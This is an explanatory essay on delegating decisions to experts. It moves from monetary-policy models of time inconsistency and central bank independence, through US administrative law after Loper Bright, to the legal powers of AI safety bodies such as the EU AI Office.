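Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, its best choice is to build the dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain from cancelling the patent, but if people expected the government to do this, they would invent less.

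Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan today stops being the best choice when it is time to carry it out. The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) treated it as the key insight of their article.

Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people and produce more. In the simplest case, x = π − expected π, where π is inflation and x is output measured from its normal level.

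Suppose the government wants zero inflation but also wants output to be 0.5 above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working. It gives both aims equal weight, so its loss is π² + (x − 0.5)², where π is inflation and x is output relative to normal. If the public expects no inflation and there is none, output stays normal and the loss is 0.25.

The government can do better by surprising people. If they expect zero inflation, its best choice is 0.25, which raises output by 0.25 and halves the loss to 0.125. But people who understand this will expect 0.25, and the government then prefers 0.375. If they expect 0.375, it prefers about 0.44. The process stops at 0.5, where the harm from slightly more inflation would cancel the gain from higher output. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 0.5, twice what it would be if the government couldn't create inflation at all. This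 0.5 of inflation is the inflation bias. The escalation resembles the one between a regulator that discounts reports and an institute that exaggerates them, and nobody is fooled in either case.

Barro and Gordon found in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981) that the amount of excess inflation depends on how strongly surprise inflation affects unemployment, how much unemployment matters compared with inflation, and how high unemployment normally is. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), they pointed out that surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so an extra 1 per cent of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to it, compared with the roughly $8 billion the Federal Reserve earned from creating money that year.

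Barro and Gordon then asked whether a government's reputation could hold inflation down without a binding rule. In their main example, the public trusts the government until it breaks its promise, expects high inflation for one period as punishment, and then trusts it again. A promise of zero inflation always fails, because the government gains as much by cheating now as it loses next period, and it cares less about next period. If δ is again the weight it gives to next period's loss, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the rate with no promise. That is about 5 per cent of the no-promise rate when δ is 0.9, and 54 per cent when δ is 0.3, the figure for a minister who will probably be out of office next year.

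### Rogoff's banker

A government that can't trust itself not to create surprise inflation can delegate the decision to someone who gains less from it. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The drawback of such a banker appears only when an unexpected shock hits the economy.

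To include that, add a shock ε, such as a jump in oil prices, which arrives after people have fixed their expectations:

x = π − expected π + ε

Society's loss is π² + λ(x − k)², where k is how far above normal it would like output to be and λ is the weight it gives to output. The banker minimises the same expression with his own weight λ'. He raises inflation until the last bit of it costs him as much as the extra output is worth, which happens when π = λ'(k − x). The shock averages zero, so the public expects inflation of λ'k. Substituting this back gives

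π = λ'k − λ'ε/(1 + λ') and x = ε/(1 + λ')

The term λ'k is the inflation bias, and it shrinks as the banker cares less about output. The rest is his response to the shock. When ε is negative and output falls, he lets inflation rise to cushion the fall, but a banker with a low λ' does little of this. Apart from λk², which no banker can change, society's average loss is

(λ'k)² + [(λ'² + λ)/(1 + λ')²] × (variance of ε)

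The table uses λ = 1, k = 0.5 and a variance of 1.

| Banker's weight on output, λ' | Average inflation | Standard deviation of output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society's) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The best banker cares about output roughly half as much as society does. A banker who cares only about inflation is worse than one who shares society's preferences, because he lets every shock hit output in full. Rogoff proved in general that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The size of that weight depends on the variance of the shocks. If the variance were only 0.1, the best weight on output, λ', would be about 0.19, and even the banker who cares only about inflation would do better than the one who shares society's preferences, with a loss of 0.10 compared with 0.30.

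A government that could commit to zero average inflation while still responding to shocks as it wished would lose only 0.5. Even the best banker, Rogoff's, closes only about half the gap from 0.75 to 0.5.

In Rogoff's model, the government appoints a central banker because of his bias, which makes up for its own inability to commit itself. The banker knows nothing that the government doesn't, so appointing one who shared its preferences would change nothing. In Dessein's argument, by contrast, the decision-maker puts up with the expert's bias to benefit from what the expert knows.

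Both arguments still depend on the government leaving the expert alone. Rogoff's later paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, describes a Congress that complains that its conservative banker won't cut interest rates. The complaint is sincere, because Congress would like more inflation once people have fixed their expectations. It reappoints him anyway, because the prospect of his serving another term keeps next year's inflation expectations low.

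Congress will find it hardest to resist overruling the banker during a crisis. With the best banker in the table, overruling him would reduce society's loss by about 0.03 in a year without a shock, but by 0.36 in a slump with ε at −2. Rogoff's example of a crisis is a country that needs to inflate away part of its debt to prepare for a war.

Some economists objected that a government will overrule its central bank as soon as the two seriously disagree. Rogoff took this seriously but replied that legislatures are slow. Unexpected inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators will usually want to stall a bill that reverses the bank's decision. The delay only needs to last about as long as the effects of surprise inflation, so even a bank whose charter the legislature could eventually revoke may be useful. A regulator whose decisions matter for decades would need a much longer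 commitment.

Another objection is that the public can never be sure what a banker's preferences are. Rogoff answered that the public can learn something about candidates' preferences from their careers, their past statements and whether their friends are bankers. A government can also give governors long terms, so that they care more about the future harm from losing their reputation.

### A ceiling for a bank that knows more

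Central banks may also know things that the public doesn't, in which case Rogoff's problem and Dessein's arise together. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, analysed a bank that shares society's goals but is tempted to create surprise inflation. Because the bank knows something about the economy that nobody else can see, it can always claim that the economy needs a stimulus. They found that a legal cap on inflation can achieve the best result.

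In their benchmark example, the hidden fact θ is the inflation rate that does the least harm at the moment, and the loss is (π − θ)² + (x − k)². The bank would set inflation at θ/2 if it could commit itself, but without commitment it sets k + θ/2. Its decisions are therefore always too high by k, like those of the institute with a constant bias b.

Suppose k is 0.5 again and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The best ceiling is then about 0.19, and it binds in 62 per cent of cases. It lowers average inflation from 0.5 to 0.12 and the loss, excluding the part that no policy can change, from 0.42 to 0.27. The loss would be 0.33 with one inflation rate fixed for all cases and 0.17 with full commitment.

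Unlike the ceiling on the institute, an inflation ceiling lowers the bank's choices even when it doesn't bind. The public knows that inflation can't go above 0.19, so it expects less inflation, and the bank needs less to produce a given surprise. The bank's excess in these cases falls from 0.5 to about 0.31.

As k grows, the best ceiling falls and binds more often. In this example, the bank should have no discretion once k reaches 1. Athey and colleagues proved that a ceiling is best for a broad class of economies if the distribution of θ meets a technical condition. They also considered rules that base today's limits on everything the bank has claimed in the past, and found that these did no better. The ceiling can still change with publicly known facts.

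The result also limits the case for independence. Athey and colleagues conclude that if a central bank has no special knowledge, the law should tell it exactly how to respond to public facts, with exceptions only for rare emergencies. They doubt that anyone can consistently believe both that central banks know little more than the public and that they should have wide discretion. They also ask why monetary policy differs so much from environmental policy, where legislators write the rules and leave the regulator limited room in applying them. They cite Romer and Romer (2000) as possible evidence that the Federal Reserve has some private information.

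### Contracts, targets and who sets the goal

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) showed that a government can get the benefits of commitment by tying the banker's rewards to inflation, without choosing a banker with unusual preferences. In the example, a like-minded banker who also loses 1 for every unit of inflation will produce zero inflation on average and still respond fully to shocks. Society's loss falls to 0.5, the best possible. The contract works even if the bank has private information.

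Governments rarely use such contracts. Athey and colleagues point out that the method assumes a banker who cares about his own pay, and that explaining why these contracts are so rare is the main problem for this line of research. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh 1995) identifies New Zealand's reform as the nearest equivalent in the early 1990s. It had clear procedures for setting short-run targets and holding the bank to account, whereas European reforms concentrated on political independence and paid less attention to incentives.

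An inflation target can do the same job as a contract. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, proposed giving the bank a target that allows for its temptation to overshoot. In the example, the government would set the target 0.5 below its preferred inflation rate. The bank would overshoot by 0.5 on average, bringing average inflation to the rate the government wants. Svensson thought targets much easier to implement than contracts, though the public might not fully believe them. If unemployment is slow to recover from shocks, a target leaves inflation too variable, and the government should also appoint the kind of banker Rogoff proposed.

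*Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, finds that a contract does better than a target when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, because this uncertainty makes inflation vary much more under a target. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1996), in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found another reason to keep the conservative banker. If wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts, the inflation bias varies from year to year, and a fixed target or contract for the banker may not remove all of it.

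Economists distinguish goal independence, where the bank chooses its own objective, from instrument independence, where it chooses only how to reach an objective set by someone else. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Federal Reserve decided that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation. Svensson assumed a bank with only instrument independence, and his inflation target still removed the inflation bias in the basic model. A government can therefore choose the objective and delegate how to reach it, as long as it can't change the target whenever surprise inflation would be convenient.

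Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected that central bankers don't try to push output above its normal level. If he is right, k is zero for them, and so is the inflation bias. A like-minded banker would then be ideal, and the case for independence would rest on keeping monetary policy away from politicians whose k isn't zero.

### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries whose laws gave their central banks more independence had lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and the lowest inflation. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

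The lack of any apparent harm to output supports Kydland and Prescott, who thought that high inflation did not raise output. It is harder to reconcile with Rogoff's model, which predicts that a conservative banker makes output more variable, raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.65 in the example. Independence may work by committing the government, as a contract or target does, without putting anyone unusually conservative in charge. Sixteen countries may also be too few to show an effect on output.

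Adam Posen argued in the mid-1990s that the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation doesn't show that independence causes low inflation. Banks and other financial firms dislike inflation, and where they are politically strong, they can obtain both an independent central bank and a government that tolerates high interest rates. In his data, the strength of financial firms' opposition to inflation predicted both independence and inflation. On this view, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without similar political opposition to inflation would gain little. In a larger group of countries, Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade.

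Part of the problem is that these studies mostly measured formal authority, as written in the law. President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election, although the law gave him no power to set interest rates. Thomas Drechsel, in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), used this episode to separate pressure from ordinary contact in records of presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. He found that pressure to lower interest rates raised prices strongly and for a long time without raising output, as Kydland and Prescott predicted. However, his method relies heavily on the Nixon years, which also included an oil shock and the end of the dollar's link to gold.

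Francesco Bianchi and colleagues studied the minutes around President Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve during his first term, and found that traders responded by expecting lower interest rates. Other causes are unlikely in so short a window, but the study measures only what traders believed, not whether the bank gave way. Carola Binder (2018) found that about 10 per cent of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Pressure may cause the inflation, but governments may also press harder when inflation is already high and interest rates are rising.

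The evidence suggests that interfering with a central bank raises inflation. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a government can lower inflation just by passing an independence law.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Trump spent much of 2025 demanding that the Federal Reserve lower interest rates, and Kevin Warsh replaced Jerome Powell as its chairman in May 2026. By September, investors thought the Fed might raise rates, because the war with Iran had pushed up energy prices and new tariffs were adding to inflation. Mint's *Trump says he ‘100% respects’ Kevin Warsh’s Fed independence*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying that Trump would support whatever the Fed decided but wouldn't be "super happy" with an increase.

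A promise not to interfere is hardest to keep after a shock like a rise in energy prices. The November congressional elections also gave the White House a reason to put less weight on next year.

The public also can't easily tell whether a central bank has given in to political pressure. If Warsh left rates unchanged, he might have yielded to the president or might have judged that inflation was about to fall. If he raised them, he might be trying to prove his independence. Hassett argued that a change so close to an election could damage the bank's reputation for staying out of politics. This doubt does harm even if the bank never yields, because people's inflation expectations depend on what they think the bank will do.

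Trump also resumed his attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook. The Supreme Court had kept her in office in June. Its ruling gave the Federal Reserve some independence but, as Rugaber (2026) noted in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, didn't define how much. The White House then set up a committee of inquiry to hear the mortgage-fraud accusations against her on 5 November 2026. The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case*, a hostile commentary that quotes New York Times reporting, reports that Hassett is one of the committee's three members and has already said the president has cause to remove her. Trump told reporters that Cook was "an automatic no vote" on lowering rates.

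### A goal that everyone can measure

Monetary policy is unusually easy to delegate because everyone can see whether the bank is doing its job. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can check whether inflation has exceeded a ceiling, and Walsh's contract can base the banker's pay on a single number. Rogoff noted that rules backed by reputation have to be simple, because the public must be able to tell when the bank has broken them. In Britain, the governor has to write a public letter explaining why inflation has missed its target by more than one percentage point.

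The results also arrive quickly. Interest rates affect inflation within a year or two, so a governor with a long term faces the consequences of his own decisions several times. Bond prices reflect investors' expectations even sooner, so a government that interferes may face higher borrowing costs within days. This makes a promise of independence easier to keep, because the people who break it are still in office when borrowing costs rise.

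Economists still disagree about how much central bank independence matters, despite decades of monthly inflation figures from dozens of countries. The evidence on how well most other expert bodies perform is much poorer. A body that tries to prevent rare disasters, such as an AI safety institute, could be much too strict or too lax for ten years without any published figure showing it.

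## How much say do US agencies have over technical AI questions since Chevron deference ended?

Few expert bodies have a goal as easy to measure as inflation, so a legislature that delegates decisions to them needs another way to hold them to its wishes. The United States relies on the courts for this. Congress, the decision-maker, passes a statute giving a task to an agency, the expert. Anyone harmed by the agency's decision can usually sue, and a judge then rules on whether the agency stayed within the statute.

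US agencies work under limited delegation, with courts enforcing the limits. Congress defines the set of permitted decisions, and judges strike down any decision outside it. But Congress often writes unclear statutes, so someone has to work out what they permit. For forty years agencies mostly did this, under the rule known as Chevron deference. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have done it themselves.

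### Discretion inside an unclear statute

Chevron deference comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could avoid the permit if it offset the extra pollution from one machine with cuts elsewhere in the plant. The Court upheld this reading and gave judges a two-step test. If Congress had settled the question, judges had to enforce its answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen.

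The Court later justified the test by presuming that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it wanted the agency to resolve the ambiguity. The agency could also change its reading, as long as the new one was reasonable too.

In the running example, suppose a statute's wording could reasonably mean any level of precaution from 0.3 to 0.7. If an agency with a bias of 0.1 may pick any level in this range, Congress's average loss is 0.022. That is worse than the 0.0087 with the best ceiling, because the limits are a by-product of vague drafting. But if a judge read the statute as requiring 0.5 for every model, Congress would lose 0.083, because the level couldn't vary with the test results. Chevron deference would serve Congress better than that reading until the agency's bias reached about 0.42.

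### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Doctrine, Expands Power of Judiciary* (Dewey and Jenks, 2024) describes the dispute behind the ruling. A fishing law lets the government require boats to carry observers who collect data. The National Marine Fisheries Service interpreted the law as also allowing it to charge boat owners for the observers' daily fees. Two groups of fishing companies sued and lost in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron deference.

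Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a court reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts inferred that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, however unclear the statute is. He wrote of any other reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". Chevron had presumed that Congress meant agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. Roberts called this a fiction, because many ambiguities are accidents of drafting that Congress never meant as a grant of authority to anyone.

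The agency now advises judges on what a statute means. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges may give its reading some weight, depending on how thorough and consistent the agency has been and how well it reasons. The agency is in a better position than an adviser in the cheap talk model, because a judge can check a legal argument. The judge also hears from the company suing the agency, which usually leans the opposite way. Krishna and Morgan found that a second expert is useful when the two lean in opposite directions, but their result assumes that both experts know the facts and that the listener can interpret what they say.

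Congress can still delegate, and when the best reading of a statute is that it gives an agency discretion, judges must respect that. Roberts described three ways for Congress to do it:

- It can tell an agency to define a term. For example, nuclear operators must report any defect that could create "a substantial safety hazard", and Congress left it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase.
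- It can tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme.
- It can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

When a law grants an agency discretion, judges check only that the agency has stayed within the limits of that grant and given sensible reasons. They can still find limits in a flexible word. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court ruled that the EPA had to consider cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate".

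The distinction came up when the Supreme Court heard *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case to *Loper Bright*. Chief Justice Roberts asked Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the fishing companies, about a law requiring the Department of Transportation to set "reasonable" length limits for trucks. Martinez agreed that the word gave the department a choice among policies. But if the law covered only trucks in interstate commerce, he thought a judge should decide what "interstate commerce" meant, although the department might know more about what happened at a particular loading point.

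### What the ruling left alone

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges review an agency's factual findings and policy choices differently from its interpretations of law. They may overturn a policy choice only if it is arbitrary, and they must accept the agency's findings from a formal hearing if substantial evidence supports them. *Loper Bright* didn't change either rule.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reinforced this leniency. An appeals court had faulted a federal agency's environmental study of a planned Utah railway, partly for not looking closely enough at the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that judges interpret statutes without deference but should defer substantially when an agency uses discretion a statute gives it, including discretion over how much to study.

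For AI, the division could separate the two numbers behind a precaution level. Forming a credence from test results is a matter of fact and prediction, while choosing how much weight to put on catastrophe is a matter of policy. If Congress had clearly given an agency the power to set the level, judges would probably review both numbers leniently, but they would decide for themselves whether that power covered the model.

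Justice Kagan, who dissented, doubted that judges could separate a statute's meaning from the facts. The Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" populations of animals, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State were one. That required knowing how much they differed from other squirrels in genes and habitat, and each such decision also helps settle what "distinct" means. It remains unclear how much judges should still defer to agencies on questions like this.

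### Justice Kagan's argument from AI

At oral argument in January 2024, Justice Kagan used AI as an example to argue for deferring to agencies. She asked who should fill the gaps in a future AI law, given how little Congress can foresee about the technology. She had already asked whether a new product to promote healthy cholesterol levels was a dietary supplement or a drug, and she wanted the health department to decide where the law gave no answer.

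In her dissent, Justice Kagan listed questions that courts would now influence, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued more generally that agencies, unlike judges, employ scientists, know how their programmes work in practice, and report to a president whom voters can hold responsible.

Roberts addressed technical questions in the majority opinion, though not AI specifically. He argued that judges have always handled technical detail, with help from the parties and from outside groups that file briefs. An agency's reading of a statute may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, so judges can draw on that expertise without having to accept the reading. Congress can give an agency the last word if it wants to.

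This dispute is about advice and delegation, and the theory partly supports each side. Roberts is right that a decision-maker may be wise to keep the decision when experts can prove what they know and opponents can challenge it. But a judge who rejects the agency's reading usually replaces it with a single rule for every case, which works badly when the right decision depends on facts that only specialists can assess. Kagan's point about accountability is also weaker in the model, where the case for delegation depends on how close the agency's preferences are to those of Congress, and a president's preferences may be far from those of both the current Congress and the one that passed the law.

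### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that wants to decide a matter of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the EPA's claim that it could push electricity generation away from coal. The doctrine began as an exception to Chevron deference and still applies now that Chevron has been overruled.

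In the model, the doctrine guards against large losses from giving a wide range of choices to an expert who may be very biased. Congress may not have considered how much it would lose if an agency used an old statute for something new and far-reaching. But the protection does harm if the agency's bias is small and Congress is too divided to pass a new law.

The justices disagree about when to use the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law didn't authorise the president's tariffs. According to Oyez, a website that summarises Supreme Court cases, Kagan agreed with the result but thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. The president himself imposed the tariffs, so courts may reject claims to sweeping power whether they come from an agency or the president.

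An agency that used a general consumer or trade statute to require a licence for every advanced AI model would probably lose in court on this ground. A narrow rule about a particular product would be more likely to survive.

### Where real AI questions fall

Four examples show how much the answer depends on the statute.

The Commerce Department decides which AI chips and models companies may sell abroad, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted actions under that act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, on which *Loper Bright* rests. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department has plainly exceeded its powers, but they can't ask a judge for an ordinary review of its reasoning. This limit applied to two technically complex and commercially important decisions in 2025. In January the department issued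 a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish them, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls are the closest US agencies come to full delegation on AI, except that the president can direct the department.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can protect consumers by acting against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include false claims about AI products. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". If the FTC sues in federal court, the judge decides what the law means and whether the FTC has proved its case. If the commissioners hear a case themselves, a reviewing court must accept their findings of fact where evidence supports them. Congress has also expressly authorised the FTC to make rules defining particular unfair or deceptive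 practices. A rule about one kind of AI deception would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a broad theory of what makes AI unfair.

**Medical devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide whether AI software is a medical device and, if so, whether it is safe and effective enough to sell. Congress gave the FDA the scientific judgement about safety, and judges review it leniently. Whether software is a device depends on the wording of the statute. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A judge would now decide what that condition means, although applying it to a model that nobody can fully explain is also a technical problem. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas relied partly on *Loper Bright* to strike down an FDA rule that treated laboratory-developed tests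 as medical devices. The case wasn't about AI, but challengers could use a similar argument against an FDA rule on software.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain when existing federal law overrides some of those laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state rules. Agencies can override state law only with power that Congress has given them. A judge would decide whether their old statutes contain that power, without deferring to the agencies, and might also treat it as a major question. Of the examples in this section, this is where the end of Chevron deference most clearly weakens an agency,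 and the effect would be to protect state regulation.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so court review usually restrains only agencies that do too much. If the FTC or the FDA chose to ignore a dangerous AI product, the people it harmed would have little chance of forcing the agency to act.

Courts are already reviewing a government department's judgement about an AI company. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports on a July 2026 hearing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had refused to let the government use them for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of the US population. In March, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, arguing that the department was punishing it for its public statements and had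 broken the rules on fair procedure. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, also in March.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that judges should defer to the officials responsible for national security. He said that the department can inspect a rifle by taking it apart but can't do the same with a frontier model, so it has to trust the developer, who might add hidden restrictions in an update. Anthropic's lawyer answered that this is true of every frontier developer. Judge Lin asked what facts justified distrusting Anthropic in particular, and said that the government's evidence had, if anything, got worse since March. Anthropic was also challenging a second designation, made under a different statute, in an appeals court in Washington.

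The dispute is mainly about free speech, so it doesn't test *Loper Bright*. It does show the limit of deference on technical questions. The government argued that its officials should be trusted because AI is hard to inspect, though that also means the officials can't see inside the models. The agency is expert in judging threats, but the developer knows more about what a particular model will do.

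### How agencies have fared in court

Before 2024, agencies won much more often when judges applied Chevron deference. Barnett and Walker (2017) found that in federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013, agencies won 77.4 per cent of the cases in which judges applied Chevron, 56 per cent of those decided under *Skidmore*, and 38.5 per cent of those in which judges gave the agency's reading no special weight. However, judges chose which approach to use, and may have chosen deference when the agency already had a good case.

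Goodwin and Holm's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 per cent. A win meant that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it overturned the rule for another reason.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under Chevron settled the meaning | 5 | 5 (100%) |
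| The wording was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had granted the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Considering the *Skidmore* factors made little visible difference to how often agencies won. In the 49 cases where the judge chose the best reading, agencies won 8 of the 15 in which the court considered those factors and 19 of the other 34.

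With only 91 cases, chance alone could move the overall figure by about ten percentage points either way. It is still clearly lower than 77 per cent, but not clearly different from the old rate under *Skidmore*. The comparison is also rough because Barnett and Walker looked only at appeals courts, and because both the lawsuits and the rules have changed. Since 2024, companies may be bringing cases they would once have thought too weak to win, and agencies may be avoiding risky rules. Both changes would raise the agencies' success rate.

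Judges often ruled against agencies by finding a statute's meaning clear even before Chevron deference ended, which suggests some continuity. Bressman's *Lower Courts After Loper Bright* cites Barnett and Walker's finding that appeals courts settled 30 per cent of cases on clear meaning, without needing to defer. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites a survey of cases from 2020 and 2021 in which this share was about 40 per cent, and agencies won only about a third of those cases.

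Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation. Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer who worked on the fishing companies' brief in *Loper Bright*, replied to them in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). He accepts the 57 per cent figure and reads the fall as evidence that Chevron deference had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. He also objects that the Court's opinion doesn't require judges to ask first whether the wording is ambiguous, so part of the framework in the table is the researchers' own. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings, but the department defends agencies in court.

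The 89 per cent doesn't show that an agency will nearly always win once Congress has granted it discretion. Judges decide whether a grant exists in the same ruling as they decide the case, so a judge who wants to uphold a rule has a reason to find a grant. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* examines this possibility using 83 of the same cases, leaving out those that gave judges little room for choice. In its analysis, outcomes appear to match judges' policy preferences, but it has too little data for a firm conclusion.

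In her dissent from the 2024 decision that ended Chevron deference, Kagan cited a study by Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018) showing that judges' politics affected their decisions less when they applied the doctrine. Roberts thought the doctrine produced inconsistent results because judges couldn't agree on when a statute was ambiguous. Even if both are right, Congress now has to guess the preferences of the judges who will read its statute as well as those of future agency heads.

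### What Congress now has to write

*Loper Bright* reversed the default for questions that a statute leaves open. Under Chevron deference, those questions went to the agency unless Congress wrote clearly to keep them. Martinez complained at oral argument that this imposed a "clarity tax" on Congress. Now Congress has to write clearly to give a question to the agency. The change matters because drafting takes time, and because legislators sometimes leave a question open when they can't agree on the answer. Otherwise, Congress would write whichever arrangement it preferred, and the default would make no difference.

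In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) argued that Congress delegates when its members would lose more politically by writing the details themselves than by letting an agency write them. They found that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, found that legislators write longer and more detailed laws when they disagree with the executive and have the time and staff to do so. Both findings fit the model, in which a more biased agency should face tighter limits.

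For AI, Congress therefore has to state what an agency may decide. It could copy the nuclear statute and require developers to report any "dangerous capability", as defined in an agency's rules. It could also explicitly authorise the agency to refuse a model, which would help against a major questions challenge. If a statute only called for AI to be safe, judges would have to decide how much power Congress had meant to grant.

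Congress would also have to choose the limits more carefully than before. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of most agencies at will, so an agency's future bias depends on future elections. That uncertainty is a reason to set a somewhat lower ceiling. Limits that depend on technical details would quickly become outdated. For example, a limit based on the computing power used to train a model might become outdated if developers found ways to build equally capable models with less. Congress could instead let the agency update the threshold within a fixed range, so that the agency could use what it learns and judges could still enforce the range.

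## Which AI safety bodies can decide, and which can only advise?

The regulator and the institute in the running example have real counterparts. Officials in Brussels, London and Washington test advanced models, but none of them can keep a model off the market on their own authority. The European Union comes closest, because the institution that employs its testers can order a company to withdraw a model. The British and American institutes can only report what they find, often to the company that built the model.

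### Who decides in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce "systemic risks". The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control among these risks. The duties began in August 2025, but the EU could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

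Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive powers to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as having sole authority to enforce them, but the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it has no separate legal existence. The Commission is therefore the decision-maker and the AI Office is its expert, although the EU's legislators had already delegated enforcement to the Commission by passing the Act.

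The Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can prompt enforcement by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model is advanced enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the Commission's rules for the panel, requires a majority of members to support an alert, or 31 votes on a full panel. Once the panel has supplied any extra information the AI Office wants, the Office has two weeks to launch an enforcement measure or close the alert.

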